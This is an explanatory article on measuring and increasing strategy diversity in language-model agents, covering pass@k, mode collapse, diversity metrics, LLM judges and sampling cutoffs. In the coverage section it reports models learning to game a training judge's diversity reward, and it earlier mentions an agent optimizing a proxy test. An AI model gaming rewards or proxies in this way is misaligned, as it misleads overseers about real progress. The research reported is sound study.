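# Inference-time techniques for diversifying the strategies language-model agents consider

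## Why do language-model agents keep returning to one strategy?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a task, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. Developers often run an agent several times on the same task, hoping that one run will succeed. Extra runs help most when they differ in substance, but they are often similar. Inference-time diversification aims to widen the range of strategies across or within runs without retraining the model.

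A bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, illustrates the problem. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's dots-per-inch value and keeps the original separately. The method that prepares a figure for saving stores the doubled value, so each save and load doubles it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. A three-line change to that method fixes the bug, and human annotators estimated that the fix would take under 15 minutes. Yet Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found that none of the 19 coding agents they compared had solved it.

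Suppose one agent makes ten attempts at this bug. The first changes the display code to halve the value after loading. The second moves that correction into a helper function, the third adds a check before it, and the fourth renames the variables and writes a longer explanation. After ten attempts, the agent has ten different patches that all use the same strategy of treating the fault as a display problem and leaving the saving method unchanged.

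An agent that considers only one strategy wastes computing. It may also pursue a measurable stand-in for its goal (here, its own test, which checks only the picture on the screen) or repeat a failure when a better strategy exists.

### Terms

An agent is a model together with the software that passes the model's actions to the outside world and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls that software a harness and treats the model and harness as one system for testing. An attempt is one complete run at a task, and a trajectory is its sequence of actions and observations. A plan is a description in ordinary language of how to do the task, written before the work starts. For example, a plan for a shopping site might be to filter by price, sort the results and select the top item (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026, *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*).

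A strategy, or approach, is the main idea behind an attempt to solve a task, as distinct from the attempt's wording or layout. "Correct the display" and "save the original value" are two strategies for the matplotlib bug. Ten patches that all correct the display have only surface-level diversity, because approach-level diversity requires at least one patch that uses a different strategy.

Attempts at the same task vary because text generation involves chance. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software randomly draws one using those probabilities. The temperature setting makes the probabilities more or less even. Running the same prompt many times in this way is called repeated sampling, and researchers usually use it as the baseline for other techniques.

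The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, so pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Researchers normally estimate pass@k from a larger batch of n attempts. If c of them succeed, *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) gives the standard estimate as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts from n. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@5 is about 45%. Pass@k depends on a reliable check, such as a test suite, to identify the correct attempt. Without one, a system has to choose its final answer by a less reliable method and may choose a wrong one.

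### The arithmetic of a narrow repertoire

Suppose that an agent chooses strategy s with probability π_s, and that the strategy then succeeds with probability q_s. One attempt succeeds with probability

p = Σ π_s q_s

and for k independent attempts

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose an agent has two strategies for a task, A and B. It chooses A 95% of the time, and A never works. It chooses B 5% of the time, and B works in 80% of cases. A single attempt then succeeds 4% of the time, and pass@10 is about 34%. If the agent chose A and B with equal probability, pass@10 would rise to about 99%, even though the agent would be no better at carrying out either strategy.

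The same even split lowers pass@1 when the agent already favors the better strategy. If A works 80% of the time and B never does, the habitual agent has a pass@1 of 76%, compared with 40% for the even split.

| Strategy that works | Share of A and B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 95% and 5% | 4% | 34% |
| B | 50% and 50% | 40% | 99% |
| A | 95% and 5% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| A | 50% and 50% | 40% | 99% |

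With ten attempts and a reliable check, the loss in the last row is barely noticeable. It matters a great deal to a user who gets one attempt, and even more to one who needs every attempt to succeed. For the latter, Anthropic recommends measuring pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct. Over three attempts, the sound habit scores about 44% and the even split about 6%.

Trying each strategy once works better than picking a strategy at random for each attempt. One attempt with each strategy solves the task 80% of the time, while two random draws from the even split solve it 64% of the time, because both may use the useless strategy. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) gives the general rule for k models with success rates p_i. The probability of at least one success is 1 − Π(1 − p_i) with one draw from each model and 1 − (1 − p̄)^k with k draws from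 their mixture, where p̄ is the average rate. The two are equal only if all the rates are the same. The rule also applies to strategies if the agent actually follows the one it is assigned.

These formulas all describe a single task. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over many tasks, as described in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), and it can hide how an agent's success is spread across them. One agent might succeed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, while another succeeds 80% of the time on the first and never on the second. Both have an average pass@1 of 40%, but the first agent's average pass@10 is 99% and the second's is 50%.

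Real agents can look much like the second one. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, two agents each attempted 80 tasks three times. Later runs succeeded in 49 of 70 cases when the first run had succeeded, but in only 16 of 250 when it had failed. Both rates would have been near 20% if the first result did not help predict later ones. The gap could arise because the failed runs shared a strategy or because the tasks were simply too hard for these agents.

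### What post-training does

A base model, trained only to continue text from many writers, learns many ways to tackle a problem. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model by rewarding good answers, and one good answer is enough to earn the reward. After this training, outputs tend to cluster around a few typical answers, which researchers call mode collapse. Human raters' preference for familiar text may contribute.

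Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of output diversity through Olmo 3, a family of open models with a version released after each training stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. In the models trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Training on pairs of better and worse answers removed another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In the models trained to answer directly, the three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 points. Vocabulary and phrasing stayed as varied as before or became more varied, as in the ten matplotlib patches. The study measured only final answers, with the reasoning removed, so it provides indirect evidence about strategies.

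Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces. In the common form for mathematics and code, a program checks each answer and gives every correct one the same reward. A solution that starts out slightly more common is sampled and rewarded more often, which makes it more common still, while a rare solution is seldom sampled and so seldom reinforced. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested this on puzzles with many correct solutions, using a checker that also identifies which solution the model gave. In 14 of 15 comparisons on a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, the correct answers were less varied after training. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) cites several earlier reports of such narrowing, mostly in mathematics.

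Large commercial models repeat a small number of answers on the same puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but they included an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem. In several kinds of puzzle, even 512 answers per problem missed most of the known solutions. However, two colourings can come from one method, so these figures don't measure how many strategies the model used. The cause also remains an inference, because there is no version of the model from before its post-training to compare it with.

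The two studies' findings on reinforcement learning are hard to reconcile. By Karouzos and colleagues' measure, Olmo models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity. Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured diversity, since that figure covers all outputs, including wrong ones, while d'Aliberti and colleagues compared only correct ones.

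Some of the missing variety seems recoverable without retraining, at least on puzzles. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a higher temperature can bring out more solutions, though it sometimes lowers accuracy, and that answers pooled from two different models cover more solutions than either model's alone. Karouzos and colleagues also concluded that the collapse cannot be addressed at inference time alone. If that held without exception, prompting and search could recover little. But they tested only one narrow inference-time change, suppressing the model's written reasoning, which did not restore diversity.

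### How early steps shape later ones

Post-training makes separate attempts resemble one another. A model is also likely to stay with one approach within a single attempt, because it generates each token from all the tokens before it, including those it wrote when it committed to that approach. For an agent, the prompt at each step also includes earlier actions and their results, so an early mistake can keep affecting later choices.

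*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compares two methods on 216 competitive programming problems from Codeforces, giving each the same budget. One method generated many independent solutions, each in a single call to the model, and the other used one long agent run with a terminal for testing and debugging. Independent solutions solved more problems at every budget. They also did better than three shorter agent runs that shared the budget. On one problem, the agent spent many steps on similar algorithms whose running time grew with the third or fourth power of the input size, and never found a fundamentally faster method.

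Fresh starts explain only part of the difference, because long agent runs are also expensive as their prompts keep growing. The study also covers only one agent framework. Dong and Shigida had a language model classify the failures, and it attributed 7.4% to cycling through similar wrong strategies and 19.3% to inefficient algorithms. The inefficient-algorithm category probably includes some cases of repeated strategies, since it covers agents that stayed with brute force when the problem called for another idea.

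Agents sometimes repeat exactly the same action. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation, and notes that OpenHands, a widely used agent framework, flags an agent as stuck after four such results in a row. Blocking exact repeats does not by itself produce a new idea. In an example from *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a small model wrote the same failing call six times. When repeats were banned, it wrote the same call with extra material attached, including fragments of the error message. This example was chosen because it was the worst task in the set, so it does not show how often this happens.

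A broader count comes from Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OdysseyArena*, a set of environments whose rules the agent must discover by acting. In one of them the agent has to switch on a row of lights, each of which responds only when certain others are on or off. The researchers read through 47 failed trajectories of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest of the more than 15 models they tested, and sorted the failures into categories that could overlap:

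- In 38 trajectories the agent converged too early on a poor strategy and did not test alternatives systematically.
- In 27 it had gathered the relevant evidence but failed to use it later.
- In 13 it repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback.
- In 2 it was unable to form a plan.

The lights task shows how an agent can converge early. Light 3 can be switched on only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent that switches on light 3 just after light 2 may conclude that light 2 is the only condition and rely on that false rule for the rest of the attempt. When Xu and colleagues gave the model the hidden rules, its success rate on the task rose from 44% to 100%, which shows that it could carry out the task once it knew the rules.

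Repeated attempts recovered part of the loss, since at least one of four succeeded on 77% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, a 44% success rate per attempt would have given about 90%, so here too the failures were concentrated on particular tasks. The count covers only one model, in environments built to require exploration. In ordinary web tasks, Aghzal and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was turning a sound plan into the right clicks and entries. Considering more plans would do little for an agent that fails at that step.

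### Where diversity can enter

Developers can intervene at several points in an attempt. The earliest is the choice of the next token, where changing the sampling rule can raise the probability of less likely continuations. Developers can also prompt the model for several approaches instead of one answer. A system can have the model write different plans before solving the problem, then carry out each plan separately. It can also keep several partial solutions open in a search tree while it decides which to extend. After a failure, feedback can steer the next attempt away from the idea that failed. For an agent that acts over many steps, developers can vary the first action so that separate attempts start from different evidence.

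## How can a new strategy be told from a rewording?

A developer who changes a model's prompt or sampling needs a way to count the strategies in its output. Reading every solution is slow, so researchers usually compute a diversity score from the text. Most of these scores change with wording as well as strategy, and some can rank solutions in the wrong order.

A small invented problem shows how. Five people each shake hands once with everyone else, and the solver has to find the number of handshakes. All three of these solutions are correct:

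| Solution | Text |
|---|---|
| Halving | There are 5 people and each shakes 4 hands, so the total is 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. |
| Halving, reworded | Everyone in a group of five has four partners; halving 20 removes the double counting and leaves 10. |
| Arrivals | There are 5 people and each greets earlier arrivals, so the total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. |

Both halving solutions add up every person's handshakes and then halve the total, because each handshake was counted twice. The arrivals solution has people enter one at a time and adds up the handshakes as they arrive. A good measure would put the two halving solutions close together and the arrivals solution further away.

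### Scores computed from the text

The simplest scores count shared words. One of them, n-gram distance, splits each solution into runs of n consecutive words or symbols. The distance is 1 minus the fraction of all runs in either solution that appear in both. With n = 2, the halving solution has 19 runs and the arrivals solution has 23. They share 9, including "there are" and "the total", so their distance is 1 − 9/33, or about 0.73. The two halving solutions share no runs, so their distance is 1, the maximum. The change of wording therefore scores higher than the change of strategy.

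Self-BLEU, from *Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, measures word overlap across a whole batch. It scores each text by how much of its wording also occurs in the other texts, then averages the scores. A lower average means a more varied batch. The result depends heavily on the length of the word sequences compared. One model in the original comparison scored 0.92 with the length set to two words and 0.41 with it set to five. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites work that found Self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse.

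Embedding distance is meant to measure how much two texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rewording a solution with synonyms usually produces only a small distance, but two solutions with different strategies can also be close because they discuss the same problem.

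Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, computed embedding distances for 8,986 pairs of long solutions to 100 mathematics problems. Most distances were between 0 and 0.04. In one pair, the task was to find the constant term of a sum of polynomial products. One solution multiplied everything out, while the other multiplied only the constant terms. The distance between them was 0.015, below the median for all pairs.

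In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) scored batches of mathematics solutions by the share of their equations that were unique. They called this logical diversity, but it also depends on how a solution lays out its algebra. One halving solution might contain 5 × 4 / 2 = 10, and another 5 × 4 = 20 followed by 20 / 2 = 10. All three equations are unique, so the batch gets the maximum score even though both solutions use the same strategy. The reworded solution in the table contains no equation, so it would not affect the score.

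### Comparing solutions step by step

Ju and colleagues tried to strip out wording and calculation before comparing solutions. In their measure, Reasoning Path Divergence, a language model first summarizes each solution in three to five steps, keeping the method and leaving out the particular numbers. An embedding model then turns each step into a vector. For every step in the solution with fewer steps, the program finds the closest step in the other solution, and it averages the distances:

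D = (1/m) Σ_i min_j (1 − cos(a_i, b_j))

Here a_1 to a_m are the steps of the shorter list and the b_j are the steps of the longer one. The order of the steps does not affect the score, and a more detailed restatement of the same solution scores close to zero. But an important idea found only in the longer list may not raise the score. The polynomial pair scored 0.259, higher than about 87% of pairs.

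To test the measure, Ju and colleagues used each of several methods to pick the most different pair of solutions to each of 100 problems. A language model then judged whether the two solutions used different strategies.

| Method of picking the pair | Pairs with different strategies |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Embedding distance, full text | 40% |
| Language model shown all the summaries | 44% |
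| Embedding distance, summaries | 48% |
| Reasoning Path Divergence | 53% |

Summarizing the solutions first clearly helped. Matching individual steps added only five percentage points on 100 problems, which could be chance.

### Human labels and an LLM judge

These comparisons depend on a model's opinion of what counts as a different strategy. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, started from human opinion instead. They defined two correct solutions to a problem as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

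- **Mathematical tools:** for example, one solution uses algebra and the other geometry.
- **Structural definitions:** the solutions set up the problem differently, for example by defining an auxiliary function or by substituting directly.
- **Representational viewpoint:** for example, one solution places a figure on coordinates and the other reasons from the figure itself.

Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each pair received two independent labels. The researchers balanced the set so that about half the pairs shared an approach, which means random labels would have agreed about half the time. The annotators agreed on 80% of pairs. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so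 people often disagree about whether two solutions share an approach.

Lee and colleagues then built an LLM judge from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The judge reads a batch of correct solutions to one problem and clusters them by approach. In early trials it made too many clusters, separating solutions because of their notation or an extra checking step. The final prompt therefore lists differences to ignore and tells the judge to merge solutions when in doubt.

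The judge matched the human reference labels on 85% of pairs. It differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed. These figures imply that it also differed on about 10 of the 16 disputed pairs, where the researchers had settled the reference label themselves. The judge seems dependable in clear cases, but its verdict on a borderline pair is weak evidence.

Diversity is worth measuring only on problems that have more than one workable approach. To find them, the researchers had GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each problem and then had Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, try each one. They kept a problem if at least three approaches led to a correct answer and the judge classified them as distinct. About a third of the 7,500 MATH training problems passed, and 469 of these became the evaluation set.

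The same filter kept 9 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 328 of the 675 in the harder OlympiadBench. So when a model repeats itself on an easy problem, there may be few other strategies to find.

### Why text scores go wrong

Lee and colleagues traced the errors in text scores to two causes. One is shared scaffolding, the text that most correct solutions to a problem contain regardless of approach, such as restated conditions, the usual setup and the answer format. In the handshake example, "There are 5 people" and "so the total is" are scaffolding, and they account for most of the overlap between the halving and arrivals solutions.

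The researchers measured scaffolding as the share of a solution's words that also appeared in other correct solutions to the same problem. The median across problems was 61%. On problems above the median, two-word overlap and embedding distance were much worse at separating pairs of solutions that took different approaches from pairs that took the same one.

The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for instance by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Local changes like this were enough to push same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs. Changing the whole presentation, for example from compact to wordy, added little.

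Both effects also occur in solutions that nobody has rewritten. In one case from the study, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method in similar notation. Two-word overlap and embedding distance both scored the two discriminant solutions as more diverse than a pair with different methods.

A score with such errors might still be good enough to rank whole batches. Lee and colleagues tested this with pairs of four-solution sets in which one set covered exactly one more approach than the other. They counted how often each metric gave the more varied set the higher score; guessing would be right half the time. All the metrics described above did well at distinguishing sets with one approach from sets with two, but their accuracy dropped substantially for two against three and three against four. The pattern held for solutions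 from three base models, larger sets, other embedding models and OlympiadBench.

Part of that drop comes from the design of the test. Four solutions form six pairs, and the number of pairs that share an approach changes much less in the harder comparisons:

| Comparison | Same-approach pairs, less varied set | Same-approach pairs, more varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
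| Two against three | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Three against four | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

A metric that averages over pairs therefore has a weaker signal when distinguishing two strategies from three. But the metrics also made frequent errors on single pairs. Embedding distance did worst for all three models. Reasoning Path Divergence, although it uses summaries and matches steps, did no better than counting two-word sequences.

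A text score can therefore help show that a model has collapsed onto one strategy, or has stopped doing so, but it is poor evidence that a technique has added a third strategy to two existing ones.

### Counting strategies

Once a judge has sorted solutions into clusters, researchers can count the clusters. The count tends to grow with the number of solutions, so comparisons need a fixed number. Approach coverage, or cov@N, is the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct solutions to a problem. If a judge sorts M correct solutions into clusters of sizes n_1, n_2 and so on, the estimate is

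cov@N = Σ_i [1 − C(M − n_i, N) / C(M, N)].

Each term is the chance that N solutions drawn from the M include at least one from cluster i. It has the same form as the pass@k estimate, except that it counts solutions in cluster i instead of correct solutions.

Suppose that 64 correct solutions fall into clusters of 60, 3 and 1. A draw of 16 always includes a solution from the largest cluster. It includes at least one from the cluster of three with probability 0.58 and the single solution with probability 0.25, so cov@16 is 1.83. Three clusters of nearly equal size would score almost 3. Coverage thus depends on both how many approaches a model can use and how often it uses each.

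The measure counts only approaches that reach the correct final answer, so an agent that tries nine different approaches that all fail gets no credit for them. A solution can also count as correct despite an error in its reasoning. Lee and colleagues print six solutions to a triangle problem in full, and two of them put the right angle at the wrong corner but still reach the correct length because they never use that angle.

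*FlowBalance* (2026), a paper on a training method, summarizes the clusters differently. It used GPT-5.5 to cluster correct solutions to problems from AIME24, a 2024 mathematics competition, and reported their Simpson diversity. This is usually defined as the chance that two randomly chosen solutions belong to different clusters, and would be about 0.12 for the clusters of 60, 3 and 1. Cov@16 gives more weight to rare strategies than Simpson diversity, which depends mostly on the common ones.

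A model's strategies can be counted by matching its solutions to a fixed catalogue of human ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, grouped published solutions to 80 competition problems into 217 strategy families, with a separate list for each problem. On a subset of 30 problems, pairs of human coders agreed on 93% of their decisions. Unlike a set of clusters, a catalogue can show which strategies a model never used. But it takes a great deal of expert work and is never complete. Models produced 50 valid strategies that were not on the lists.

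### What coverage shows about training

Earlier evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model's output came mostly from counts of distinct answers. Lee and colleagues used cov@16 to test whether it also narrows the range of approaches. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems and measured coverage on 150 problems from their evaluation set. Every version of the model had solved each of these problems at least 16 times in 64 attempts, so the results leave out the problems that the model solved least often.

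Ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 15% to 28%, while cov@16 fell from 2.30 to 1.79. The researchers also tested three methods that add a reward for diversity, based on embedding distance, differences in wording, or equations that no other solution in the batch contains. To check the judge, they repeated the clustering with Claude Sonnet 5.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | cov@16, GPT-5.2 judge | cov@16, Claude judge |
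|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| With reward for embedding distance | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| With reward for different wording | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| With reward for unique equations | 1.88 | 1.71 |

Coverage fell in every case under both judges. The differences among the trained models are much less certain. The reward for unique equations ranked best under one judge and worst under the other, and when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, the methods' ranges overlapped. None of the diversity rewards reliably preserved more approaches than ordinary training. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, all three rewards left coverage lower than ordinary training did.

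The rewards for wording and equations preserved the quantities they targeted. Between training steps 25 and 100, the score for varied wording rose, and 81% of the gain came from larger differences between solutions that shared an approach. The model had learned to write the same few strategies in more ways. A developer who watched only the wording score would have concluded the training was working.

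Lee and colleagues then tried rewarding rarer approaches directly during training. A judge built from an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, clustered the correct solutions to each problem, and each solution in a cluster of n received a bonus of 1/√n. Coverage fell by 18%, from 2.03 to 1.66, when measured with the same judge. When measured with a GPT-5.2 judge that wasn't used in training, it fell by 38%, from 2.30 to 1.43, well below the 1.79 left by ordinary reinforcement learning. Two other bonus formulas also left coverage below that of ordinary reinforcement learning when measured with the GPT-5.2 judge.

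The researchers concluded that the model had learned to produce differences that the training judge counted but an independent judge did not. The result comes from a single small model. The human labels covered only solutions from base models, so they did not directly test the GPT-5.2 judge on text from models trained in this way. Even so, the gap between the two judges is a good reason to use one judge for optimization and another for measurement. An inference-time method that uses a judge to pick varied candidates applies a milder form of the same optimization pressure, so a different judge should evaluate its results too.

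### Where one strategy ends

Any count of strategies depends on how finely the researcher divides them. All six printed solutions to the triangle problem first use the same theorem to divide one side into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then find the remaining length with a ready-made formula, one with Stewart's theorem and one with the law of cosines. A researcher could count these as one strategy because they share a first step, or as three because they find the remaining length in different ways.

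Published instructions to judges differ on how distinct two solutions must be to count as different strategies. Lee and colleagues tell their judge to merge solutions that differ only in how they execute the same idea. Ju and colleagues treat substitution and elimination, two standard ways to solve a pair of equations, as the same method. The judge prompt in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also counts two solutions as different when they share a general approach but differ in crucial intermediate steps. People who catalogue solutions make similar decisions. For a problem about counting towers of colored cubes, Yang and colleagues placed a solution by inclusion–exclusion, which subtracts the invalid towers from the total, in the same family as one that divides the valid towers into cases.

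The boundary may shift even within one study. Ju and colleagues had a model classify the problems in their pool, and it labeled 58% as having solutions that all used one strategy. At that rate, a method should find a pair of solutions with different strategies on at most about 42% of problems, but Reasoning Path Divergence apparently did so on 53%. The 100 test problems may have had unusually varied solutions, or the two judge prompts may have divided strategies differently. A figure such as 1.79 approaches therefore means little on its own, and comparisons are useful only when they use the same judge, prompt and problems.

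The direct tests of these metrics also covered only mathematics problems with definite answers, using solutions from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues expect that programming, scientific discovery and open-ended planning may need their own definitions of what counts as a different approach. Agents add a practical difficulty because their trajectories include file contents and command output as well as the model's own text. Two attempts to fix the same bug could share most of that material while using different strategies, which would make scaffolding an even larger problem for text scores.

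## Does changing how text is sampled produce new strategies?

Changing the sampling rule takes almost no effort, because the model and prompt stay the same and only the way the software picks tokens changes. It reliably changes the wording of a solution but changes the strategy much less often. The probabilities involved in picking a single token partly explain why.

### Temperature and cutoffs

At each step, the model gives every token i a score z_i, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with T as the temperature:

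p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. As T approaches 0, the software picks the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Suppose a model is choosing among three candidates for the first word of its solution to the handshake problem. "Each" and "Every" both lead to the halving solution, while "Imagine" leads to the arrivals solution.

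| First word | Strategy | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each | Halving | 4 | 72.1% | 57.4% |
| Every | Halving | 3 | 26.5% | 34.8% |
| Imagine | Arrivals | 0 | 1.3% | 7.8% |

Doubling the temperature raises the chance that ten attempts include an arrivals solution from 12% to 55%.

Real vocabularies are much larger, and that can undo the gain. If we add 50,000 tokens that would make nonsense at this point, each with a logit of −12, they share 0.4% of the probability at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 they share 91%, so most attempts begin with nonsense, and "Imagine", which begins the rare strategy, drops to 0.7%, less than it had at a temperature of 1.

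Cutoff rules address this by discarding the less probable tokens before the draw, often after the temperature adjustment. Three are common:

| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Result in the example at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable tokens | With k = 3, only the three useful words |
| Top-p | The smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | With p = 0.9, the three useful words and about 44,000 nonsense tokens |
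| Min-p | Every token at least a set fraction as probable as the top one | With a fraction of 0.1, only the three useful words |

Top-k works here only because k matches the number of useful words, and that number changes from step to step. Min-p keeps "Imagine" because it is 13.5% as probable as "Each". At a temperature of 1, "Imagine" would be only 1.8% as probable, and min-p with the same threshold would discard it.

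### Where the randomness goes

Most steps in a solution can be worded in more than one way. If 20 steps each offer two interchangeable words, the model can write more than a million different texts that all use the same strategy. The choice of strategy may depend on only a few tokens, and an unusual opening does not determine it. A solution that begins "Imagine five people in a room" can still count pairs in the usual way, by multiplying 5 by 4 and halving the result.

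Repeated sampling can produce the same strategy each time. In an example from *Agent-Conditioned Routing* (Kalyanasundaram, Kadu and colleagues, 2026), the task is to find the acceleration of a body that rolls down a slope without slipping. Four solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.9 all balanced forces and torques, although a solver can also use conservation of energy or Lagrangian mechanics, which derives the motion from energies. More samples don't necessarily help. On one problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, 50 temperature samples used only two methods, while eight runs of the researchers' own technique found a third. The researchers selected both problems as illustrations.

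### Why cutoffs miss good alternatives

The cutoffs in the handshake example could work because every useful word outranked every useless one. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested whether real models rank tokens that well. They call a token valid if at least one acceptable response continues from it, and they separate two faults in a model's probabilities:

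- **Order miscalibration:** valid and invalid tokens are mixed together in the ranking, so a cutoff loose enough to keep the valid ones also admits invalid ones.
- **Shape miscalibration:** the model puts most of its probability on a few valid tokens, while a long tail of unlikely tokens contains many invalid ones. A higher temperature then moves much of the probability into the invalid tail, as it did with "Imagine".

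To test the order, the researchers took a partly written response, added each candidate token separately and let the model finish each version greedily. An LLM judge decided whether each result was acceptable. The researchers could then score any cutoff on precision (the share of retained tokens that are valid) and recall (the share of valid continuations that remain reachable).

In a story-writing task with Qwen3.5-35B, lowering the cutoff as far as the 80,000th-ranked token made precision fall sharply near the top of the ranking, while recall was still rising slowly far down it. Even the best possible cutoffs did progressively worse over two and then three consecutive tokens. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better. With precision held at 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size.

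Such losses multiply over a long response. A cutoff that keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each step keeps only 12% of them after 20 steps. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a similar result for any rule that keeps only the top-ranked continuations, however it sets the cutoff. If many steps force a trade-off between precision and recall, a rule of this kind that keeps most outputs valid can reach only an exponentially shrinking share of the valid ones.

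The researchers also measured what these rules exclude. For the first two steps, a filter allowed only tokens that the judge had already labeled valid, and the model then continued normally. For the ordinary rules, they searched for the settings that gave the most diversity while keeping at least 80% of outputs valid.

| Sampling rule | Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
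|---|---|---|
| Valid tokens only, first two steps | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cutoff | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Correcting just two tokens produced the most varied outputs on both scores. However, the reported spread around each embedding score was 0.11 to 0.15, about as large as the biggest gap between those scores. Both scores also measure only the text, so they don't measure whether the extra variety included new strategies.

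To study shape, the researchers used tasks with a known list of valid answers, such as producing random digits or naming a random US state. They define diversity as e^H / |V|, where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over valid answers, e^H is the effective number of answers, and |V| is the number of valid answers. If a model asked for a random digit gives 7 in 90% of cases and the other nine digits equally often, its effective number of answers is 1.7 out of 10, for a diversity of 0.17. For three digits chosen independently this way, the effective number is about 5 out of 1,000.

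Olmo-3-7B-Instruct showed this kind of decline on random digits, losing more diversity on longer sequences at any given level of validity. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions including a perfect ranking, near-perfect validity limits diversity to about 2^−m of the full range, where m is the number of steps with more than one valid token. Ten such steps would leave about a thousandth of the range.

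The state-naming task shows that the two faults can occur separately. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a cutoff set using only the number of valid tokens at each step reached perfect validity and perfect diversity. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and top-k, top-p and min-p fell short because they cut the ranking off in the wrong place. On random digits, even this cutoff did not easily reach high diversity.

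This evidence explains why valid but rare outputs are hard to sample. Extending it to strategies is an inference, because the main tests use stories, digits and place names, tasks where variety is itself the aim.

### The dispute over training-level remedies

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Artificial Hivemind* that if a model's own probabilities limit the diversity of its responses, the remedy may have to come from training. They based this on 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the average embedding similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

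They then tried min-p at 0.1 with a temperature of 2. Near-duplicates became less common, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and 81% were above 0.7. The researchers called for more general solutions in training, partly because different samplers suit different tasks and users would have to choose among them. In their comparison of samplers, they reported the similarity of the min-p responses but not their quality.

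Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the failure of one sampler is weak evidence about other inference-time methods, and that Jiang and colleagues tested no training-level remedy. They also argue that min-p was a poor test case. Its developers had presented it as a way to increase diversity, but a 2025 reanalysis of their own human ratings found no advantage over ordinary samplers in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Schaeffer also led that reanalysis, so it is not independent support. The scores from Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest at most a small benefit, with 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for no cutoff.

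The two teams also disagree about what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, whose similarity is about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of paired responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent repetition therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

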